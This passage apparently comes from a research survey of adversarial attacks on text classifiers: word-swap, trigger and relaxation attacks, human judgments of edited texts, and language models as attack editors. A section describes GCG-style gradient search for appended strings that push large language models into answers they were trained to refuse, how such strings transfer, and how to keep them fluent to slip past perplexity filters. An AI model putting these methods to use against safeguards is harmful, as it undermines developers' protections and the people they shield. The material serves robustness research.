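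2. Both words must be the same part of speech.
3. The program may not replace very common words such as "the", or swap one form of a word for another form of it.

With one or two swaps per review, only 41 attacks succeeded, or 2% of the reviews that the network had labelled correctly. That rate is too low for an attacker to rely on, but some of the 41 are very good. In one that a human editor could hardly improve, the reviewer remarks that "Enigma" is a good name for such an obtuse film, and HotFlip changes "good" to "terrific". The remark is still an insult, perhaps a sharper one, but the classifier labels the review positive.

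The strict conditions probably explain most of this low figure. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gave HotFlip 50 substitutes per word from a masked language model and let it change a quarter of each text. HotFlip then succeeded against BERT on 56.1% of SST reviews, while a greedy attack that ran the classifier on substitutes from the same source succeeded on 87.8%. Ren and colleagues had found a similar gap between estimating a synonym's effect and testing it.

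### One phrase for every text

HotFlip has to start again for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single phrase, a *universal trigger*, that changes the label of almost any text when an attacker puts it in front. The search minimises the average loss for the wrong class c′ over many texts x:

minimise over t: average of J(F, [t; x], c′)

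where [t; x] is the text with the trigger t in front. The program starts with "the the the" and averages the gradient over a batch of texts. It then uses the HotFlip estimate, with the sign reversed because the loss for the target class should fall, to list promising replacements for each word of the trigger. It measures the true loss of these candidates on the batch, keeps the best, and repeats.

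Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express praise or blame, because putting "amazing" in front of a complaint would be a trivial attack. On SST, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding this to the start of positive reviews reduced an LSTM's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, so the three words changed the label of about two thirds of the reviews the model had labelled correctly. For negative reviews, the trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers had a larger effect, as accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

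Triggers, like the hot training phrases of Liang and colleagues, come from gradients over many texts and push a new text towards a chosen class. But Liang and colleagues count phrases that are already influential in the training texts, while Wallace and colleagues directly optimise the effect of adding a phrase. Counting also favours common words, so a list of frequent phrases would never have included the words in the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, found that these words had an average frequency of 14 in SST, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews.

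In another task, word statistics alone did almost as well as gradients. In the SNLI sentence pairs, putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut one classifier's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03% when that sentence followed from the first. Wallace and colleagues compared such triggers with a ranking by *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(word, class) = log [P(word, class) / (P(word) · P(class))]

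This is high for words that appear in a class more often than chance would predict, and "nobody" ranked highest for contradictions. Three high-ranking words, "no", "tv" and "naked", chosen without any gradient search, each reduced another classifier's accuracy from 89.5% to less than 4%. So the classifiers had learned to associate certain words with contradiction, and an attacker with the training texts could find those words by counting. "Nobody" and "no" may change the correct answer, though, since a reader could well take either word as a denial of the sentence after it.

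Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, compared several ways of finding three-word triggers for positive SST reviews:

| Source of the trigger | Trigger | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | | 91.0% |
| Frequent words in negative reviews | bad, much, characters | 38.1% |
| Random words, keeping those with the best loss | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11.3% |
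| Gradient search | sucks lifeless lifeless | 8.6% |

On positive reviews, gradient search did much better than choosing words by frequency, but only slightly better than trying random words on the classifier. Its advantage over random words was larger on negative reviews, where accuracy fell to 9.3% with gradients and 20.3% with random words. The table provides little evidence about adversarial examples, though, because most of these triggers are open insults. Adding "sucks lifeless lifeless" above a positive review may make a reader unsure whether the reviewer liked the film.

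### Making triggers readable

Wallace and colleagues' triggers need no human editing, but they clearly don't read like ordinary prose. Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021), in *SEPP*, group trigger and hot-phrase attacks together and write that inserting or deleting hot phrases makes a text less fluent. This is obviously true of the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", but not of the clauses that Liang and colleagues wrote by hand.

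Song and colleagues tried to replace this writing with a text generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. They computed the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to those numbers and changed them step by step to raise the loss. They kept the numbers within a fixed distance of their starting values, because numbers unlike those in the generator's training produce bad text. They ran this search from 256 starting points and chose a trigger based on its effect on the classifier's accuracy and its fluency as measured by GPT-2, an early language model.

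One eight-word result is "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". It reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%, while a nonsense trigger of the same length reduced it to 15.5%. For negative reviews, the corresponding accuracies were 8.6% and 2.9%. Crowdworkers judged 44% of the texts with these more fluent triggers to be natural, compared with 23% of texts with nonsense triggers and 83% of unedited texts. The generator therefore closed about a third of the gap between nonsense triggers and unedited texts. Irrelevance may partly explain the rest, because a sentence about windows is out of place at the top of a film review even if it is grammatical.

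Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the gradient search but accepted only certain grammatical patterns, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun. They also penalised *perplexity*, which is high when a language model gives the words a low probability. The search produced phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and reduced accuracy on positive reviews to as little as 4%. That phrase is good English and relevant to a film review, but it states the opposite verdict. The triggers became more natural but less valid, and the paper measures only the classifier's accuracy.

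### Optimising probabilities instead of words

The attacks described so far use the gradient to jump from one real word to another. *Continuous relaxation* temporarily replaces the words with probabilities, which can change by tiny amounts, and returns to words only at the end. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses it in the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA).

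For each position in the text, GBDA stores a score for every *token* in the classifier's vocabulary, a token being a word or part of a word. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Instead of one token's embedding, the classifier receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If a position is 70% "good" and 30% "decent", for example, the classifier receives

0.7 · e(good) + 0.3 · e(decent)

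Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the scores. But a blend of two words might fool the classifier even if neither word does so alone. To reduce this risk, GBDA uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and sharpens the softmax so that one token usually gets most of the weight. When the search ends, the program draws tokens according to their probabilities, producing up to 100 versions of each text and stopping when one fools the classifier.

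The probabilities also let GBDA include the quality of the text in the search. It minimises the average, over random draws of the blended text π, of

ℓ(π, y) + λ₁ · NLL(π) + λ₂ · ρ(x, π)

The first term is the classifier's score for the correct class y minus its highest score for any other class, plus a safety margin, or zero if the total is negative. The second is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model, which is low for fluent text. The third, ρ, measures how far the meaning has moved from the original x, using word vectors that depend on context. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily the objective penalizes clumsy wording and changes in meaning.

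GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 99.2% to 7.1% on DBpedia, taking about 20 seconds per text. Unlike PWWS, GBDA isn't limited to synonyms, which helps against topic classifiers. In a news report on Turkey's talks about joining the European Union, it changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and "Turkey" to "Barcelona". The classifier then labeled the report Business instead of World, with 100% confidence. Most readers would probably still file it under world news, but the edits changed its meaning, because the possible new EU member is now Barcelona instead of Turkey.

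Without the fluency term, the same report contained "accessrage negotiations". But requiring fluency and similarity makes the attack harder. When Guo and colleagues raised the weight λ₂ from 10 to 20 and 50, the edits became less aggressive, but the attacker had to draw more versions to reach the same drop in accuracy on other classifiers. Hou and colleagues later set λ₂ to 200 on AG News because low values produced very poor texts. In their test, GBDA succeeded 70.3% of the time, while Guo and colleagues' figures imply about 97%. The two teams attacked different copies of BERT, so the weight may not explain the whole difference.

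Hou and colleagues' own attack, TextGrad, uses one set of probabilities for which positions to change and another for which substitute to put there. It optimises both together under a limit on the number of changes. The substitutes come from a masked language model, so TextGrad gives up the whole vocabulary for a shorter list. Its attack term drops to zero as soon as the label changes, after which the search works only on fluency. These are the results on SST reviews against BERT, where a lower perplexity means more fluent text:

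| Attack | Attack success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.1% | 278 |
| TextFooler | 82.8% | 431 |
| GBDA | 85.7% | 314 |
| BAE | 86.6% | 287 |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 266 |

TextGrad is best on both measures here, and its success rate depends heavily on the share of words it may change. It succeeded 31.6% of the time with a limit of 5%, 56.8% with 10%, and 93.5% with the 25% used in the table.

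Hou and colleagues then asked four annotators to label 100 of TextGrad's successful texts as positive or negative. On average, the annotators gave only 43.5% of them the original label, compared with 39.8% for BAE. They therefore agreed with the classifier's supposedly wrong answer more often than not. If the same share held for all of TextGrad's successes, the attack would produce a valid adversarial example for about 41% of the reviews, not 93.5%. The sample is small, and Hou and colleagues call the test preliminary, but it suggests that the fluency term made the texts readable without preserving their meaning.

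Both attacks are limited to replacement. GBDA has one set of scores for each existing token, and Guo and colleagues say the method doesn't easily extend to insertions and deletions. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) uses the same relaxation to substitute parts of words, and adds loss terms that limit changes in a word's appearance and length.

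### Gradient search against large language models

Some attacks on large language models are also based on the swap estimate. Their loss measures how far the model is from giving a particular answer, often one its developers trained it not to give. They search for a string that lowers this loss when added to the request. The best-known version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Like the search for universal triggers, it uses gradients to propose swaps and the true loss to choose among them.

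In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models of many sizes to classify spam and IMDB film reviews, then used GCG to add ten tokens to the end of each text. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam, robustness did not improve as steadily with size, and a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Howe and colleagues read a sample of the attacked texts to check that the added tokens hadn't changed the correct label. This is easier to guarantee for a string at the end of a text than for a swap in the middle of a sentence.

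They also found that the success rate rises smoothly as the attacker uses more computing time, so a failed attack may only need a longer search. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tries to reduce the computation in each step by skipping the backward pass and using a separate predictor to estimate the gradient from values computed in the forward pass. An estimate suits this task because the gradient only has to produce a good shortlist, and the attack still uses the true loss to choose from it.

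An attacker without access to a model's gradients has to find the string on another model and hope it transfers. TextGrad's success rate on SST reviews fell from above 93% to between 50% and 65% when Hou and colleagues tried its texts on a different classifier. Results vary much more for large language models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) reports high success rates for strings found on Llama 2 or Vicuna and used unchanged on other models, including GPT-3.5. In *Snare* (2026), strings found on a model almost never worked on a copy of the model with additional defensive training, or vice versa. Transfer between different designs depended on the model used for the search, and strings found on LLaMA-3-8B transferred best.

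Most of these strings are as unreadable as "zoning tapping fiennes", and perplexity filters catch them easily. According to *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), requiring the string to be coherent during the search often stops the attack from working against robust models. Its method uses a second language model to guide the search towards fluent text, without direct access to the target's gradients.

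## What readers make of edited texts

An attack success rate counts every text whose predicted label changes, even if no reader would accept the edits. Only people can tell how many of those texts are valid and natural, and the original papers used very few judges: two for TextFooler, three each for HotFlip, BAE and BERT-Attack, five for CLARE and six for PWWS (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*). Independent studies with more judges report worse results, but their findings also differ from one another. Estimates of the share of TextFooler's successes that are valid range from 4% to 93%, largely because researchers asked readers different questions about different texts.

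### Labels and suspicion

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to label film and business reviews as positive or negative. They showed the edited reviews, none longer than 50 words, to 378 adults. Each participant first read five edited and five unedited reviews in random order, never both versions of the same review. For each review, they chose a label and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more edited reviews beside the originals and rated how well each preserved the meaning, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

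This report has not yet described four of the attacks. FGA is a faster version of the genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues, and IGA is another evolutionary method. PSO takes its substitute words from HowNet, and Kuleshov, named after its first author, uses a greedy search.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
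| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All edited texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unedited texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | |

Random guessing between two labels would be right 50% of the time, so BAE and CLARE did little better than chance at keeping the label. But they were also among the three attacks that readers found least suspicious. Both take their words from a masked language model, whose suggestions fit the sentence but may change its meaning.

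Readers gave 28% of the edited texts a different label, but they also mislabelled 11% of the unedited ones, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points. For the four attacks at the top of the table, the difference from unedited texts wasn't statistically significant. These four mostly produce valid texts, but none of the nine attacks produces texts that look as natural as the originals.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found almost the same rates of suspicion in an earlier study, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They mixed MR film reviews edited by TextFooler with unedited ones and asked crowdworkers which ones a computer had altered. The crowdworkers suspected 57.0% of the edited reviews and 18.6% of the unedited ones.

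Dyrmishi's participants were also fairly good at finding the altered words. When they suspected a text, they marked 45% of its altered words. In a separate set of texts, where they knew how many words to look for, they found 52%. The 23 students who read Liang and colleagues' edits found 2%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Dyrmishi and colleagues asked for the words only after a participant had called the text altered. Participants suspected 60% of the altered texts, and multiplying that by 45% suggests that they found roughly 27% of all altered words, still more than ten times the students' rate.

 

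Dyrmishi and colleagues' results count against the idea that the students missed edits because English was their second language. Participants with professional but non-native English picked out edited texts with 64.6% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for native speakers and 57.0% for people with limited English. The editors' skill and the roughness of the DBpedia entries are more likely reasons.

Unclear writing was readers' best clue that a text had been edited. They suspected 87% of the edited texts whose meaning they called unclear, but only 26% of those they called very clear. Texts with more altered words also looked more suspicious and were harder to understand, though readers labelled them no less accurately. A low replacement rate therefore seems to improve naturalness more than validity.

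One finding about grammar in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues looks like a mistake. They report that readers were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors, and that readers saw fewer errors in texts with more altered words, although a grammar checker found more. When readers saw the edited text alone, CLARE had the highest error rate (53.8%) and BERT-Attack the lowest (23.7%), but the order reversed when they compared it with the original (16.4% for CLARE and 55.4% for BERT-Attack). The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar. If the analysis counted "yes" as a report of an error, that would explain all of these oddities, and readers were actually more suspicious of texts with bad grammar, as one would expect.

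### Meaning, one swap at a time

An edit can change a text's meaning without changing the label people would give it. Morris and colleagues showed ten crowdworkers the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot's genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). Jin and colleagues had presented TextFooler as preserving meaning, grammar and the labels people assign, but one of its edits changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

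The individual ratings are noisy. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular answer for a given pair.

In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) evaluated individual word swaps. They took 100 swaps from each of four attacks on BERT and showed ten workers an 11-word fragment before and after each swap. The workers rated how much they agreed that the fragment kept its meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

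| Attack | Average rating | Swaps rated above 5 | Estimated share of texts with only acceptable swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | below 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is the source of the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of these adversarial examples don't preserve meaning. Nobody read the whole texts to arrive at it. Hauser and colleagues calculated it from the single swaps:

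P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

p(i) is the share of successful texts with exactly i swaps, and q is the share of acceptable swaps. With TextFooler's q of 0.24, the chance that a text is valid is 24% with one swap, 5.8% with two, and 1.4% with three. Since most successful texts contain several swaps, the overall share of valid texts is tiny.

The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false. They think the estimate is generous anyway, partly because readers should be less willing to accept several changes together than each one alone. But good swaps could cluster in certain texts, which would raise the true share of valid texts. If every text had three swaps that were either all good or all bad, 24% of the texts would be valid instead of 1.4%. The definition of a valid text is also very strict, because one doubtful swap disqualifies a whole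 review. The ratings of single swaps are solid evidence that the "synonyms" are often poor, but the 96% to 99% estimate is much less reliable.

### Why the same attack scores 4% and 93%

TextFooler appears in all of these studies and in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, which compared programs with crowdworkers. TextFooler's results depend heavily on the test.

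| Study | What the judges read | What they judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* | IMDB reviews, edited version only | Positive or negative | 93% kept the label |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of up to 50 words, edited version only | Positive or negative | 85.9% kept the label |
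| Morris and colleagues | Reviews beside the originals | Meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of up to 50 words beside the originals | Meaning | 2.47 out of 4 |
| Hauser and colleagues | 11-word fragments beside the originals | Meaning | 24% of swaps acceptable |

The biggest difference is between preserving a text's label and preserving its meaning. In one IMDB review, TextFooler changes "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". This reverses the phrase's meaning, and the classifier labels the review positive. Readers still gave the edited review 1.0 on a five-point scale, the most negative score, presumably because the rest of it remains a complaint. The edit therefore counts as a success if only the label has to be preserved, but not if the meaning does too. Conversely, Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern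 from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Edited reviews keep their label more often when they are long, because a long review repeats its verdict. BAE kept the label of 82% of the IMDB reviews in the crowdworker comparison, but only 55.4% of the short reviews that Dyrmishi and colleagues used and 39.8% of the SST sentences that Hou and colleagues' annotators read. PWWS kept the label of 93% of the long reviews that Ren and colleagues tested and 74.8% of Dyrmishi and colleagues' short ones. Differences in scoring and text selection may explain part of the gap. The crowdworker comparison averaged about three ratings per text and dropped texts with an exactly neutral average. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose their texts to cover light and heavy edits evenly, so they probably showed more heavily edited texts than the attacks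 would normally produce.

Edits are also harder to find in long texts. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, annotators with academic writing experience knew they were reading an attacked article and had to highlight its most suspicious paragraph. They still found synonym swaps hard to spot.

Showing readers the original text makes a change from "dullest" to "neatest" hard to miss. Without it, they have no way of knowing that the word was changed. People who receive an edited message almost never have the original, so showing only the edited text is the fairer test of validity and naturalness, though judging semantic consistency requires both versions.

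The wording of the question can decide the result. Morris and colleagues warn against a ready-made crowdsourcing form that asks how similar two sentences are, because people tend to call sentences similar if they share most of their words. When Hauser and colleagues first ran their test, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fitted the sentence, so the researchers had to add a note explaining what they meant.

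More recent studies differ just as much. For *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), linguists compared two edited versions of 199 texts with the originals. They judged meaning and authenticity separately because the two can conflict. In the instructions' example, "save" sounds more authentic than "knock" as a replacement for "destroy", but reverses the meaning. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 people rated how realistic a statement was, given a summary of the events it described. The edited statements scored as well as the originals, but this is a lenient test of meaning, since a detail can change a lot and still fit the summary. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that two attacks on a classifier of financial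 news kept the correct label in 59% and 50% of cases. It attributes the variation in such rates across papers to a lack of agreed standard settings.

### Success rates under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues reran the TextFooler attack with stricter limits, to block the edits that make successes invalid. They asked people to rate word pairs and whole texts at different similarity scores, then set each minimum similarity at the score where the average rating reached "agree". This raised the minimum between the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical, and the minimum between the two texts to 0.98. They also added a grammar checker.

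| Texts | Success with TextFooler's rules | Success with the stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

For the surviving edits, readers' average rating for meaning rose to about 4 on all three sets of reviews. Workers who tried to tell edited MR reviews from unedited ones were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%, while guessing would give 50%. One surviving edit changes "film" to "films" in a line where the reviewer tells people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. BERT then labels the line positive, though readers would still take it as negative.

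The word threshold reduced the attack's success rate the most. Removing it raised the rate on MR from 10.6% back to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead gave 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker gave 11.6%.

More than a tenth of reviews may be open to attack without a change in meaning, since the stricter figures only measure what this program can do under these rules. Hauser and colleagues point out that such high thresholds also reject swaps that people accept. The program can also swap only single words, and only for neighbours in one embedding space, so an editor with more freedom might do much better.

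Morris and colleagues also applied their rules to the search methods from TextFooler and the genetic attack. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% on MR) but needed more than 160 times as many queries. TextFooler's reported success rate had been higher than the genetic attack's because its rules were looser.

Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version with the previous version, not the original. A text can therefore pass the check at each of ten small steps and still end up far from the original. When they made the program compare every version with the original, at the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

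It is unclear how far automatic checks can be trusted. Hauser and colleagues found that people were much more likely to accept word swaps with high similarity scores. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), a study of texts that attackers plant in training data, found only weak correlations between such scores and human judgments. These findings can both be correct, since the first concerns single swaps and the second includes paraphrases of whole texts. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that similarity filters let through many words with the wrong meaning, and that the usual grammar checker misses most wrong verb forms. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, a grammar checker flagged 17.7% of the edited texts, while readers who had the originals for comparison saw new errors in 40.6%.

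### Letting people discard the failures

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) wanted to build a reliable set of adversarial examples for GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. They collected examples with 14 methods and used people as the final filter. They report in the abstract that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. The paper's own breakdown doesn't support this figure, though it has become a popular summary of the field's problems.

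In the first of two rounds, a program discarded machine-made examples that fooled one model but not the other two, and word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. This removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone had read them. An example that fails to fool a second model may still be valid, so the removal rate is little evidence of how readers would judge the examples.

In the second round, five trained crowdworkers labelled each remaining example. Wang and colleagues kept an example only if at least four workers agreed and the majority chose the original label. They dropped 30% to 40% of the examples for lack of agreement and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. People therefore rejected between 50% and 70% of the examples they saw, which is still a poor result for the attacks but well below 90%.

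The effect on success rates was drastic all the same. TextFooler's success on SST film reviews fell from 95.4% to 9.0% after both rounds.

TextBugger, which makes typos in important words, did best in this test. Before any filtering, its SST examples had an agreement score of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for TextFooler's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers can apparently repair a misspelling more reliably than they can interpret an odd synonym. This fits with "flim" being harmless in Liang and colleagues' *Maisie* entry.

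### Crowdworkers against programs

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* tested whether people choose better replacement words than programs do. Each of 43 crowdworkers edited four IMDB reviews to try to fool RoBERTa, which labelled 93.8% of ordinary reviews correctly. They could replace single words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the sentiment and grammar. The interface showed the classifier's new confidence after every swap and coloured each word by its saliency, measured by occlusion. Other workers then judged the 170 results, along with edits of the same reviews by four programs.

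| Editor | Label changed | Of these, readers saw the original sentiment | Both, roughly | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |

The fourth column multiplies the two before it, and is approximate because the sentiment figures leave out texts with a neutral average. People did worst on this measure. Among the texts that kept their sentiment, people's edits also looked no more natural than the programs' edits. But people introduced fewer grammar errors than most of the programs did. 35% of the reviews they edited had more errors than the original, compared with 57% for TextFooler and 92% for BAE.

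The workers' one clear advantage was that they used fewer queries, but this advantage is smaller than it looks. The 10.9 figure excludes the queries used to compute the saliency colours, one per word, which would come to hundreds for a typical IMDB review. TextFooler's 515 includes the queries it uses to rank words. If both were counted the same way, the workers would probably need about as many queries as BAE and TextFooler, though still far fewer than the other two attacks.

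The paper's average time of 111 minutes also needs careful reading, because it is for "the task", which means all four reviews, or about 28 minutes each. Workers had to submit at least 15 swaps per review, even if they succeeded sooner. The standard deviation was 120 minutes, so a few very long sessions, perhaps with breaks, may have raised the average. Even so, Liang and colleagues needed only about 15 minutes per text, and all 26 of their published texts fooled the classifier.

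The ban on adding words is probably the main reason for the difference. Liang and colleagues could add a clause that attributed praise for an iPod to other listeners, which a single swap can't do. The workers could fool the classifier when they had more freedom. In practice rounds, they succeeded with 80% of the adversarial reviews they wrote from scratch and 86% of the word swaps they made when they didn't have to preserve anything.

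The workers also had a harder task because they were editing reviews. It is easier to change a review's verdict by accident than the topic of an encyclopedia entry, and most of Liang and colleagues' texts were encyclopedia entries. The saliency colours showed the workers where to edit but not what to write, whereas Liang and colleagues had lists of hot training phrases for the class they were aiming at. The workers also had to fool RoBERTa, a much stronger classifier than Liang and colleagues attacked.

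Lack of training alone is unlikely to explain the workers' low success rate. They had completed three practice tasks, and academics with experience in language processing succeeded even less often at the same task. But Liang and colleagues had presumably spent months working with the attack, which neither group had done.

In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) returned to these edits but analysed only those that kept the sentiment. People's substitutes were typically about 1.8 times rarer than the words they replaced, while TextFooler's were about 12 times rarer. Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler chose rarer words on AG News, where the median word it removed occurred 736 times in the training texts and the median word it inserted occurred 18 times. People's substitutes were also closer in meaning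 to the original words than those of any program except the genetic attack. But most of the progress came in the first six swaps, so requiring 15 may mainly have taken up time and spoiled the text.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which participants paraphrased whole statements rather than changing only single words. They tried to change whether a classifier labelled each statement truthful or deceptive, while watching its confidence. They had much closer to the freedom that Liang and colleagues' editors had.

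### Insertion and deletion

Nearly all of this evidence concerns replacement. Morris et al. and Hauser et al. tested attacks that swap words, and the crowdworkers were only allowed to swap words too. Dyrmishi et al. say that readers may react differently to insertions and deletions. One of their nine attacks, CLARE, can also insert and merge words, but they don't report results for each type of edit, so any of the types could explain CLARE's low validity.

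Wang and colleagues included insertions, such as random web addresses and the phrase "and true is true" repeated five times. They exempted these from the human filter because they considered such additions valid by definition. That is reasonable for a web address but wouldn't be for an added clause of praise, and five repetitions of "and true is true" sound unnatural. Song and colleagues asked readers about added phrases, but these came at the start of the text and were unrelated to it. For clauses that an editor has fitted into the text, the main evidence still comes from the 23 students.

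*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that deletes some words and replaces others with a masked language model's suggestions. Human judges found that 7% of the resulting texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper attributes most of the changed meanings to the replacements and suggests that the deletions caused much of the nonsense. Almost all of the judged texts targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have forced more damaging edits.

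Ordinary human editing seems far less harmful. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) examined natural changes to reading passages, such as copy-editing, that made a question-answering model fail. Annotators could still find the right answer in 86% of 210 cases. The editors weren't trying to fool a model, so the figure doesn't measure how well a deliberate attacker would do, but it does show that classifiers and similar models can fail on edits that readers find unobjectionable.

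### Which readers the attacker has to satisfy

Researchers who build attacks can answer much of this criticism by saying that not every attacker needs natural text. Morris and colleagues, who are among the critics, give the example of people who share illegal copies of documents. The readers know someone has altered the file to get past a filter, and don't mind as long as they can read it. Whether a sentence looks suspicious also depends on the setting. One that passes in a small child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

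*VertAttack* (2024) is an extreme case that prints words vertically. The text looks obviously strange, but crowdworkers still labelled 77% of 100 attacked film reviews correctly, compared with 81% of the originals. The classifiers' accuracy under attack was between 7% and 26%. The attack completely fails Dyrmishi and colleagues' standard of naturalness, but it could be very useful for getting a message past a filter that no human supervises, if readers only need to understand it.

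Dyrmishi and colleagues accept the argument and say they don't want to call any attack worse than claimed. They ask researchers to state which system and which readers an attack is meant for, and to choose the measure accordingly. No attack in their study did best on every measure. FGA aroused the least suspicion, while IGA kept the label most often. Suspicion matters most for a phishing email, which has to look genuine, whereas an abusive comment may only need to stay abusive.

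The argument doesn't apply to invalid texts, however, because an abusive comment that has lost its insult is no use to the attacker, whoever reads it.

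## Using a language model as the editor

A large language model can take over most of the writing that Liang and colleagues did by hand. If an attacker supplies the words "romantic", "movie" and "directed by", the model can write a fluent sentence that connects them to a light aircraft. It can suggest a paraphrase that works only in one particular sentence, such as replacing "different from" with "not". With a search engine, it can look for a true fact that links a record label to the word "company". It can also compare the edited text with the original and flag changes in meaning.

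Researchers have tested these abilities unevenly. The experiments below use language models mainly to choose synonyms and to paraphrase, and hardly at all to insert facts. Most of them follow roughly the same loop:

1. The language model proposes rewrites of the text, or of one part of it.
2. The program runs the classifier on each rewrite.
3. A filter rejects rewrites that have moved too far from the original meaning.
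4. If a rewrite changes the label and passes the filter, the search ends. Otherwise the program asks for more rewrites, often starting from the most promising one so far.

The filter can also be part of the score that guides the search. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use this reward in one of their attacks:

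R = S − λ(1 − E)

S is the number of signs, from 0 to 5, that the target's answer departs from its source document. E is 1 if a separate language model judges the rewrite equivalent to the original, and 0 if not. With λ above 5, a rewrite with E = 0 always scores below one with E = 1. The targets here are models that answer questions, but for a classifier the loss could replace S.

### Better synonyms, fewer successes

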